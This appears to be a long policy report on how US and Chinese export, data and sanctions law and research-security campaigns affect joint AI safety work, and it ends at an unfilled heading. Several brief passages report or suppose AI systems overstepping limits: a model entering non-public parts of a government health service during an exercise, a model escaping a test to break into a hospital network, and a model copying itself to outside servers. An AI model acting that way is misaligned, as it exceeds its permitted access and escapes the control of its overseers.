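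Two entries may affect ordinary safety work. The ban on malicious-code technology could cover a private program that tests a model's safeguards by making it write malware. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a licence, even though defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's published answers to reporters mention an exemption for defensive testing. The ministry also proposes to ban exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, so a detailed biological test report could cause legal problems in China as well as in the United States.

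### Overseas copies, APIs and open weights

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive its answers. The customer never gets a copy of the model, so the ministry does not count API access as an export of it. BIS has long reasoned similarly about cloud services, but it departed from that reasoning in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

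The exclusion also has commercial value. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) observes that the exclusion could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government monitors more sensitive transfers. The exclusion does not address distillation, so a foreign developer could still train a model on the answers.

The table shows how the proposal would treat a model in the restricted class, based on Xinhua's account of the ministry's answers. An automatic licence is a simplified approval that would let the exporter proceed, in most cases, as soon as it filed the paperwork.

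| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Answers a foreign tester's questions through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Releases the weights publicly for the first time | Automatic licence or similar |
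| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar may be available |
| Sends technology abroad for joint research that uses foreign resources | Automatic licence or similar |
| Installs an unpublished copy on a foreign tester's servers | Ordinary licence, unless a simpler route applies |

API access is enough to test whether a model gives dangerous answers, but interpretability researchers usually need the weights, and would have to wait for a public release or use one of the licensing routes.

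The proposal exempts only technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it is stricter than the EAR on work being prepared for publication. A Chinese researcher who shares a draft containing restricted technology may therefore need the joint-research route. The rare-earth notice exempted basic research, but the AI announcement mentions no such exemption. Most alignment papers should still be unaffected, because the ministry's spokesperson said the great majority of AI technologies would remain free to export.

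### Registration before adoption

The changes were still a proposal when public comments closed on 15 November 2026. They take effect only when the ministries publish a final catalogue, so a laboratory should check for one before each transfer. But registration has been compulsory since the day of the announcement and remains so until the final catalogue is in force.

An exporter of a listed technology must register before it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology to someone abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. On the form, the exporter states the recipient, their country, the purpose and the expected price. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is listed. The registration requirement also covers transfers that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October.

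荣 traces the concern about foreign control to Manus, a company that built an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's investment-review office prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the acquisition had ended. A Chinese safety start-up that moves abroad or accepts a foreign buyer could face similar scrutiny if it owns listed technology.

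The draft is milder than some options officials had reportedly discussed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft appeared, describes closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu from June 2026. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. That account rests on reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from legal scholars, so it is weaker evidence of government policy than the published draft.

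### Data that may not leave freely

Test results can fall under data law even if they contain no controlled technology. The Data Security Law of 2021 divides sensitive data into "important" and "core" classes according to the harm a leak could do to national security or the public interest. An organisation must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad. The Personal Information Protection Law sets separate conditions for personal data.

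The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, relaxed these rules in March 2024. Data from international academic cooperation need no assessment, standard contract or certification if they contain no personal information or important data. An organisation also need not apply for an assessment of data as important unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data count as important.

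A table of how often a model refused harmful requests should therefore be easy to send. Transcripts of conversations with real users are harder to send because they may identify people. A laboratory could remove identifying details or use invented conversations. Neither step would help if the transcripts contained a listed technology, such as a method of writing malicious code.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. This can conflict with US export controls. If BIS asks a Chinese laboratory for records of how it used a private American testing program, the laboratory may need that approval to answer.

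### Liability for following foreign sanctions

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, another country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Article 12 lets a Chinese party harmed this way sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and recover its losses. The government can also place people or organisations under countermeasures, such as freezing their assets, refusing them visas and forbidding dealings with them.

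Two other instruments carry similar risks. The Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules let it order people in China not to comply with a particular foreign law. It can also put a foreign company on its Unreliable Entity List for cutting off Chinese businesses on non-commercial grounds.

The law does not specify whether an American who refuses to send code to a company on the US Entity List is carrying out a discriminatory measure. A court could plausibly rule that doing so is one, since the Chinese government objects to many of these listings. The danger depends on what the American has in China. An evaluator with a Beijing office and a Chinese bank account has more to lose than a two-person non-profit in Berkeley.

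### Travel limits and official approval

The main accounts of travel limits rest on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to its sources, officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports and could not travel freely.

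These reports partly support each other, but neither is based on a published order. They concern people at prominent companies, so they are weak evidence about university alignment researchers. On the public record, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding attendance at NeurIPS 2026, which makes that conference harder to pay for but does not forbid researchers from attending.

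Besides the catalogue, China's public approval requirements include 2018 rules on scientific data. When a government-funded researcher publishes in a foreign journal that wants the underlying data, the researcher must first deposit the data with their own institution. This lets the institution check the data, but the rules do not require a separate licence for every foreign co-author.

### Sending a checkpoint to a US evaluator

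Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants an American non-profit to check the safety of an unreleased model. The company plans to send its unpublished test results and a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training). Neither party is on any government list.

The company first compares the checkpoint with the draft thresholds. The model has 2.2 trillion parameters but uses only 60 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It has trained on 40 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token:

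6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^25

That is about a seventh of the computation threshold, but the model is still in the restricted class because it has more than 2 trillion parameters in total.

The company should therefore register before sending the checkpoint, because it would probably be letting someone abroad use listed technology. If the proposal has become law by then, the company will need a licence. An independent safety test might not count as joint research, so the company should ask the ministry whether it can use the automatic route. It could avoid the problem by offering API access instead, but then the evaluator couldn't examine the model's internals.

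The company next reviews its test results. It can probably send the scores. It removes personal details from the transcripts and, until it has legal advice, holds back any that contain malicious code or methods involving dangerous microbes.

On the American side, the evaluator needs no BIS licence to receive the files. Returning an improved checkpoint would be an export, but it would probably need no licence while the company is unlisted, because the weights are likely to be EAR99.

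The two countries' laws could conflict if BIS added the company to the Entity List during the test. The evaluator would then need a licence to return even the company's own unpublished weights, and BIS would probably refuse the licence. Returning the weights anyway would violate the EAR, but the company might sue in China under Article 12 if the evaluator kept them. A contract that does not require the evaluator to return the weights would weaken such a claim, but could not rule it out.

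An evaluator that finds something dangerous might want to show the weights to a US government institute, but a Chinese licence might allow only the recipient and purpose named in the application. A US authority might also have the legal power to demand the weights, even though the Export Control Law requires the foreign user of a controlled item to promise not to pass it on without permission. The company can reduce this risk by naming every expected recipient in its application.

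A Pentagon evaluator would face a stricter rule if China classed the checkpoint as a dual-use item. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025) reports that China banned dual-use exports to US military users in December 2024. The suspension China announced in November 2025 covered a different clause, on materials such as gallium and germanium.

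## How much collaboration has been lost?

Scientists in the United States and China have worked together less since the late 2010s, partly because of American investigations of researchers with Chinese ties. The main statistical studies find losses of roughly 6% to 11% in the output or citations of the scientists most exposed, but none of them measures AI safety separately. In one count of joint AI safety papers, China was still the largest foreign partner of US authors in 2022, though such a count leaves out projects that never began.

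Part of the loss seems to come from a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work because they fear the law or are unsure what it requires. When an American professor turns down a permitted project with a colleague in Shanghai, there is no refused licence or court case to record it, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence in publication records, careers and surveys.

### The China Initiative

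The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small share of the cases included that charge. In many others, prosecutors accused researchers of hiding Chinese posts or income while receiving US federal money.

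*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) puts the total at 77 cases, based on a tally by *MIT Technology Review*. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists came under open investigation and that prosecutors charged about two dozen.

Several prominent China Initiative cases against academics failed wholly or partly. The authorities arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. Chen's laboratory closed and the research group dispersed. According to AIP, prosecutors concluded a year later that they could not sustain the charges, and a judge dismissed them all. Anming Hu won an acquittal. The Wire China describes the two cases as a turning point after which universities began to question the initiative publicly.

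In September 2022 a judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of defrauding two federal agencies by not disclosing a part-time job at a Chinese university. *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) reports that two other academics also received milder outcomes that week than prosecutors had wanted, though none of the three had yet escaped punishment entirely.

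By then Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, had formally ended the initiative, on 23 February 2022. In the speech announcing the decision, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he defended the department's motives but accepted that grouping cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" of bias. He also acknowledged scientists' warnings of a "chilling atmosphere". In future, prosecutors would consider whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it affected national or economic security. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would be less likely to face charges.

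A parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, probably affected more scientists. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities calling for investigations into undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% concerned China. Some of these scientists lost their funding or jobs, but criminal investigations were rare. The commentary *Pandora's Box* quotes a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledging that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

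Investigations may be increasing again. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at the law firm Nixon Peabody, told a panel in June 2026 that there had been a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China. This is one lawyer's impression, not a national count. Seth (2026), in *'China Initiative 2.0'*, adds that most of the investigations had not led to charges. But a home search or questioning at the border can frighten a researcher's colleagues even if prosecutors never bring a case.

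### What the main studies measured

Three of the four main studies compare people exposed to the tensions with similar people who were less exposed. The fourth is a survey with no comparison group.

| Study | People studied | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China in 2010–2014 | 78,086 who had foreign co-authors, but none in China | Citations down 10.5%; medical and life-science papers down 2.1% |
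| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with many US co-authors and no European ones | Researchers in China with many European co-authors and no US ones | Citations down 6%; papers in top journals down about 9% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and US-based scientists | Students and scientists who were not ethnically Chinese | Entry to US doctoral programmes down 15%; scientists' output down 8–11% |
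| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at US universities | None | 65% worried about collaborating with China |

### Scientists with partners in China

In Jia and colleagues' raw data, average citations to a year's papers by scientists with Chinese partners fell from 383.8 in 2015–2018 to 147.4 in 2019–2021. In the comparison group, they fell from 114.0 to 47.9. Both averages fell because recent papers have had less time to attract citations. If the first group's average had fallen by the same proportion as the second's, it would have ended at about 161, and the actual figure was 9% lower. The estimate of 10.5% comes from adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences between the groups.

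The scientists kept publishing almost as many papers, but those papers had less influence. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who gave three explanations: lost NIH money, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to work with Chinese institutions. Several had become less willing to start projects with partners in China and had moved to other topics. Since a joint project can take years to produce a paper, the study may understate the long-run loss.

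The fall in citations to American scientists with Chinese partners may overstate the decline in their work, because some of the fall could reflect changed citation habits in China. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American research less after 2016, and Americans with Chinese partners probably had more readers there to lose.

A 2021 survey by Lee and Li, which Aghion and colleagues cite, covered 1,949 researchers at top US universities. Of the scientists who had done research involving China in the previous three years, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was a wish to distance themselves from collaborators in China because of the China Initiative. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, although it relies on researchers' own accounts of their motives.

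The survey also implies that most of these collaborations survived. The South China Morning Post's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown* reported in 2022 that joint US–China papers had fallen in 2021 while both countries' total output was rising. The number of scientists declaring posts in both countries had dropped by more than 20% in three years, a sharper fall than for other pairs of countries.

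The fall in dual affiliations makes counts of joint papers harder to interpret. A scientist who lists both an American and a Chinese university can make a paper look international without any foreign co-author. If that scientist gives up the Chinese post, the number of joint papers may fall even though no collaboration has ended.

### Students and scientists who leave or never come

Flynn and colleagues used 129,223 public CVs to study where doctoral students enrolled. After 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student chose a US programme fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. About 24% of all students in the sample enrolled in the United States, so this is a relative drop of about 15%. For students with degrees from highly ranked universities, the drop was 5.7 points. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students stayed away from US doctoral programmes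 between 2016 and 2019.

Many of these students went to other English-speaking countries instead. A student who chose Toronto over Stanford could still work with Americans, so science as a whole lost less than US universities did.

The timing suggests that law was only part of the cause. Enrolment began to fall in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Output also fell among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States who had no professional ties to China and little reason to expect an investigation. Student applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to perceived hostility.

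That conclusion is plausible, but the sample is not typical of all students, because people who post their CVs publicly tend to publish more than those who don't. The researchers also inferred ethnicity from names, which can produce mistakes.

In Xie and colleagues' survey, 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Their most common reason, given by 84%, was fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form. About two-thirds worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

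These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin academics in general. The survey was carried out for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, and the respondents were not a random sample. Xie and colleagues warn that the choice of respondents and pressure to give expected answers could both exaggerate the harm. The survey also ran from December 2021 to March 2022, as the Chen case collapsed and the China Initiative ended. But two similar surveys produced consistent results.

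When asked why they felt unsafe, respondents chose anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%). Changing research policy would therefore address only some of their worries.

Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published version of the study, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began, but they had already been rising for years as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige.

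Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who ran a centre for vision and learning at UCLA, was one of those who left. He later became dean of Peking University's AI institute. Xie and colleagues present his return as part of an exodus that the China Initiative caused. Their evidence for his motive is an article that circulated on Chinese social media, so it is hard to know how much the initiative influenced his decision.

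### Effects on researchers in China

Aghion and colleagues found that researchers in China who had depended on American co-authors did not find equally accomplished replacements. The losses were greatest for the most successful researchers, in fields that Americans dominated, and when the American had played a leading role in the joint papers. Americans probably dominated much of AI in 2018, which suggests that AI researchers in China may have lost more than average.

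Aghion and colleagues estimate a smaller national effect, with the loss of American co-authors reducing China's total number of papers by about 4%. They suggest that without that loss, researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. In this rough calculation, they appear to attribute the whole decline in joint papers after 2018 to US policy, so the result is better read as an upper estimate.

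Other researchers have found less harm. Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and estimated a considerably smaller effect, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline in the output of researchers in China who had relied on American science. However, they identified this group by the papers the researchers cited, and their data stop in 2019. The two findings are compatible because a researcher can keep reading American papers after a collaboration ends. Losing a co-author may do more damage than working in a tense climate.

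### Reluctance where no rule applies

*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Americans treat Chinese partners differently when export law is plainly not an issue. In the experiment, 7,154 US-based scientists and 1,249 people who work in or study US policy saw a hypothetical National Science Foundation proposal that had passed peer review, was unclassified and was outside export controls. The researchers randomly varied the field and the foreign partner's country (Germany or China).

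| Response to the proposal | Scientists: partner in Germany | Scientists: partner in China | Policy community: partner in Germany | Policy community: partner in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund without extra conditions | 47.5% | 29.7% | 68.2% | 27.6% |
| Fund with extra safeguards | 50.9% | 65.8% | 29.6% | 59.8% |
| Reject | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 12.6% |

Each person saw a randomly chosen country, so the difference must come from the partner's location. The difference was similar for Asian scientists in the United States, which makes racial prejudice a less likely explanation.

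Few people rejected the Chinese partnership outright. Most wanted additional safeguards, such as a check for military ties or a ban on surveillance uses. These can be sensible, but they take time, so a researcher with a choice of partners might prefer one in Germany.

The proposals concerned batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, so the experiment did not test reactions to AI safety. Scientists more often wanted a project with China to serve a global public good, such as health or the climate. That preference could help safety research if reviewers saw the work as a public good, or hurt it if they saw it mainly as AI research.

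### Joint papers on AI safety

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, used an existing dataset to find AI safety papers by US researchers and record the countries of their co-authors. China overtook the United Kingdom as the US researchers' largest foreign partner in 2017 and kept that position through 2022. Bucknall and colleagues excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

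Each country's part in these papers is expressed as a yearly percentage rather than a number of joint papers. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain, so adding the countries' percentages together would exaggerate how much American safety research involves foreigners. A large majority of it has no foreign co-author.

China remained the largest US research partner throughout the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. This is good evidence against a complete collapse in collaboration, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because China could keep first place even if the number of joint papers fell or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

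Later figures cover AI as a whole. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. She sees research networks dividing into two clusters, one around each country. Her finding is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues', since joint work can decline while China remains the largest US partner.

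Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China about seeing "very few, if any" collaborations between the United States and China, and said that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. An AI professor at an American public university told the publication that colleagues tended to "overreact" to be safe, and that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find.

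Ren's observation cannot be true of AI as a whole, because US and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. It could still be true of Ren's own circle, or of newer projects that have not yet produced papers.

Chinese researchers have meanwhile taken a larger role in the collaborations that continue. Wu, Esposito and Evans (2025) used machine learning to identify who led nearly 6 million papers with authors in two countries. Scientists at Chinese institutions made up 30% of the leaders of US–China teams in 2010 and 45% by 2023. On current trends, China should match the United States in leading international AI research before 2030. An American researcher who avoids Chinese partners may therefore miss projects that a Chinese group would have designed and run.

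### Why the causes are hard to separate

COVID-19 closed laboratories and borders in 2020, soon after the investigations began, so it could also explain some of the decline. It does not affect the results of Flynn and colleagues, whose data end in 2019. Jia and colleagues found that the decline started in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Their later estimates could still include some effect of China's unusually strict COVID-19 policies.

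Visa refusals can reduce collaboration by keeping foreign students out of American laboratories. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants in the period they studied. That period ended before Proclamation 10043, the May 2020 ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers, so visas may explain more of the later losses.

**Prosecutions and investigations.** The China Initiative and the NIH campaign began within three months of each other in 2018. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean all the new US restrictions on joint research that year. Their 6% is therefore the combined effect of those restrictions, and it can't be used to determine how much the prosecutions contributed.

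When an AI developer stops publishing its methods, its staff have fewer papers to write with researchers abroad. The number of US–China papers would then fall even without government pressure. None of the four main studies separates the effect of company secrecy from that of policy. Secrecy probably matters more in AI than in the life sciences because companies do so much of the leading AI work.

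**Chinese policy.** In March 2020 China stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals. It had also spent years recruiting scientists back from abroad. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argues that China's political controls, ideological supervision and strict data rules make foreign researchers reluctant to commit themselves there.

The growth of Chinese science may explain part of the decline in collaboration with the United States, because researchers in China can find more good partners at home. Authors based in China wrote 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double their share in 2020. But growth alone should also have reduced the share of Chinese papers with European co-authors. Aghion and colleagues found that this share kept rising after 2018, while the share with American co-authors fell sharply.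 That contrast is some of the best evidence that relations with the United States were a separate cause of the decline.

### What the evidence implies for AI safety

Only Bucknall and colleagues' count concerns AI safety directly, and it does not estimate a loss. Any other conclusion about AI safety is inferred from research on other fields. Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, while Aghion and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues combined many sciences. Xie and colleagues came closest to AI. They found that engineering and computer science faculty were more likely than others to want to avoid federal grants, but the difference disappeared after they accounted for how afraid people were to do research.

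Losses could be smaller in AI safety than in medicine, because the NIH investigations hurt scientists partly by threatening grants they needed, whereas some safety researchers work for companies or privately funded non-profits. But losses could also be larger, because governments treat AI as strategically important and many of the people who might do the work were born or trained in China.

Any loss is harder to detect in AI safety because the field is young. Jia and colleagues could follow 35,140 scientists who already had partners in China before the investigations. Far fewer people worked on AI safety in those years, so there is no group that large to follow. If fear mainly prevents new partnerships, a young field could lose many of them without a visible drop in its joint papers.

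None of these studies measured the effect of export controls or sanctions separately from other pressures. They mostly examined investigations, undisclosed ties and general hostility. Counts of joint papers are also a poor measure of what export law prevents, because the EAR let researchers exchange material they intend to publish. The law is more likely to stop researchers from sharing private code, unpublished weights and confidential test results across the border.

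The figures also predate the strictest research-security rules. Jia and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Bucknall and colleagues' last complete year is 2022, so neither dataset reflects any effect of the Pentagon and NSF bans on work with listed institutions, the collaborations that universities ended under Pentagon pressure, or the 2026 boycott of NeurIPS.

An updated count of joint AI safety papers would help, especially if it compared US–China papers with US–UK papers from the same years. Changes that affected the whole field, such as greater company secrecy, should appear in both series. A fall in the US–China series alone would suggest a cause specific to relations between those two countries, but researchers would still need interviews or surveys to learn whether it was American law, Chinese policy or fear.

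## What joint safety work still goes on?

American and Chinese officials are holding talks on AI risks, and scientists from both countries still meet, write joint reports and study each other's published models. Almost all of this work uses material that is already public, meant for publication, or too general for export law to cover. Joint work on unreleased models or private code is much harder to find, even where the law would allow it.

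### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva. Yang Tao of the Chinese Foreign Ministry chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judged from China's account that the meeting produced "very limited consensus" and no agreement.

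Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of intergovernmental talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed days later that they had agreed to hold the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators took over most of the coordination because, according to an analysis published by Fudan University, their teams already met often and had a stable channel. The analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards trade-related issues, including export controls.

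Some former US officials supported the talks on security grounds. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said they give Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed AI during the trade consultations. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the governments promise little more than an exchange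 of views on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November.

The two sides have described the agenda differently. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to compare how each country tests advanced models before release and keeps humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, proposes first agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It also calls for more countries to have a say.

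Both sides want the incident channel, but its design is unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would have to be reported, or what either government should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian wants deadlines, a list of information to share, and consequences for failing to report.

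OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the US government would have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to meet the threshold for reporting. Without a report, the Chinese government might have mistaken it for a deliberate attack.

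Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week, so the talks have not led Washington to relax its controls.

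It is unclear whether the separate November session took place. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri still described the session as scheduled for that month in a Caixin opinion article. As of early December, the two governments have agreed to run an incident channel but have not published rules for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What officials may exchange

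Export controls place few limits on US officials in these talks. General discussions of risks or testing practices involve little or no controlled technology. If officials need to send something controlled, Licence Exception GOV can cover exports that a US agency makes for its own official use or for a lawful programme with a foreign government. Most sanctions programmes also exempt the official business of the federal government. Research-security conditions apply to grant holders and their universities rather than to diplomats.

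Other laws are more restrictive. Officials may not give China classified information without authorisation. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information unless the law allows it. An agreement between the two governments to talk therefore does not permit a US official who has helped to test an unreleased model to pass the developer's training methods to Beijing.

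Congress has also restricted which agencies may take part in talks. The Wolf Amendment, part of annual spending laws since 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from most bilateral work with China unless they meet special requirements. It does not apply to the Treasury, which leads the current talks for the United States.

These allowances for officials do not automatically extend to companies. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. The Treasury could tell Chinese officials which model was responsible and how to recognise its activity. But if the developer's engineers emailed the hospital an unpublished program for detecting the model, that would be an ordinary export, subject to the usual checks on the recipient. Neither government has said whether an alert through the new channel would change that.

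Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. A warning that a model has begun to copy itself to outside servers, for example, could be useful without the model's weights or source code.

### Unofficial dialogues

Academics, former officials and company staff also meet without representing their governments. These "Track II" meetings cannot bind either country, but participants can explore ideas that officials may later take up.

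One long-running series of China–U.S. dialogues covers AI and international security. More than 30 people attended its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Yuyuan Tantian proposed similar subjects for the official talks a year later.

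The participants exchange judgements and definitions, which are unlikely to count as technology under the EAR even though the meetings are private.

Research-security rules are more of a problem. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which takes part in the series, is on the Pentagon's section 1286 list. Americans are still allowed to attend, but a professor who depends on Pentagon grants might prefer to stay away.

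Other meetings cover AI as part of a wider agenda. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, helped convene four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing in October 2025 on chips, AI and mobile networks. The participants then published their recommendations in the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing for a semi-official, or "Track 1.5", dialogue that included AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

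The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve more technical experts. Senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, have met in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or substantially helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

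The scientists publish their conclusions as short joint statements. The red lines in these statements specify behaviours to prevent without explaining how to produce them, so the statements contain little that export law could control. American scientists may discuss and sign one even with staff of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List.

### Joint reports and research agendas

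The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to manage them. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Chinese contributors have included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom China nominated to the advisory panel.

The report draws mainly on published research and is itself written for publication, so American and Chinese contributors may exchange drafts under the published-information exclusion. Relying on published work also limits what they can learn from each other. They can assess a published experiment on deceptive models, but they can include a company's confidential results only if the company agrees to release them.

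Scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions have also agreed on what to study next. They met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after deployment. The document is public and describes problems and promising approaches in general terms.

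Two laboratories can share a research agenda without running experiments together. The agenda can help them avoid duplicating work or make their results easier to compare. For example, an American group and a Chinese group might both test whether models hide their mistakes, but publish separately and never exchange private code. Counts of co-written papers would not include this kind of cooperation.

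### Government institutes and China

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belong to an international network of government bodies that study advanced AI. The network, which does not include China, began in November 2024 with members from those two countries as well as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

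The members test models together to learn whether their methods give consistent results. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. A later exercise, led by Singapore, compared the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin. Researchers could download the weights of all three models, so the institutes did not need to send confidential weights across a border. They still had to agree on test questions and scoring, but they could publish both.

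Tests of unreleased models depend on the developer's cooperation and sometimes on government approval. In September, for example, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

China created its own counterpart in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing organisations that includes Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy. US export law would not stop CAISI from comparing published methods with the association, but the Academy's Entity List status would complicate sharing private American code with the whole coalition.

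China's absence from the network is mainly a political choice by governments, since no export rule determines membership. Chinese institutions can still repeat the network's published tests on the same open models and compare their results. But they have no say in choosing the tests and do not see unpublished findings.

### Testing Kimi K3

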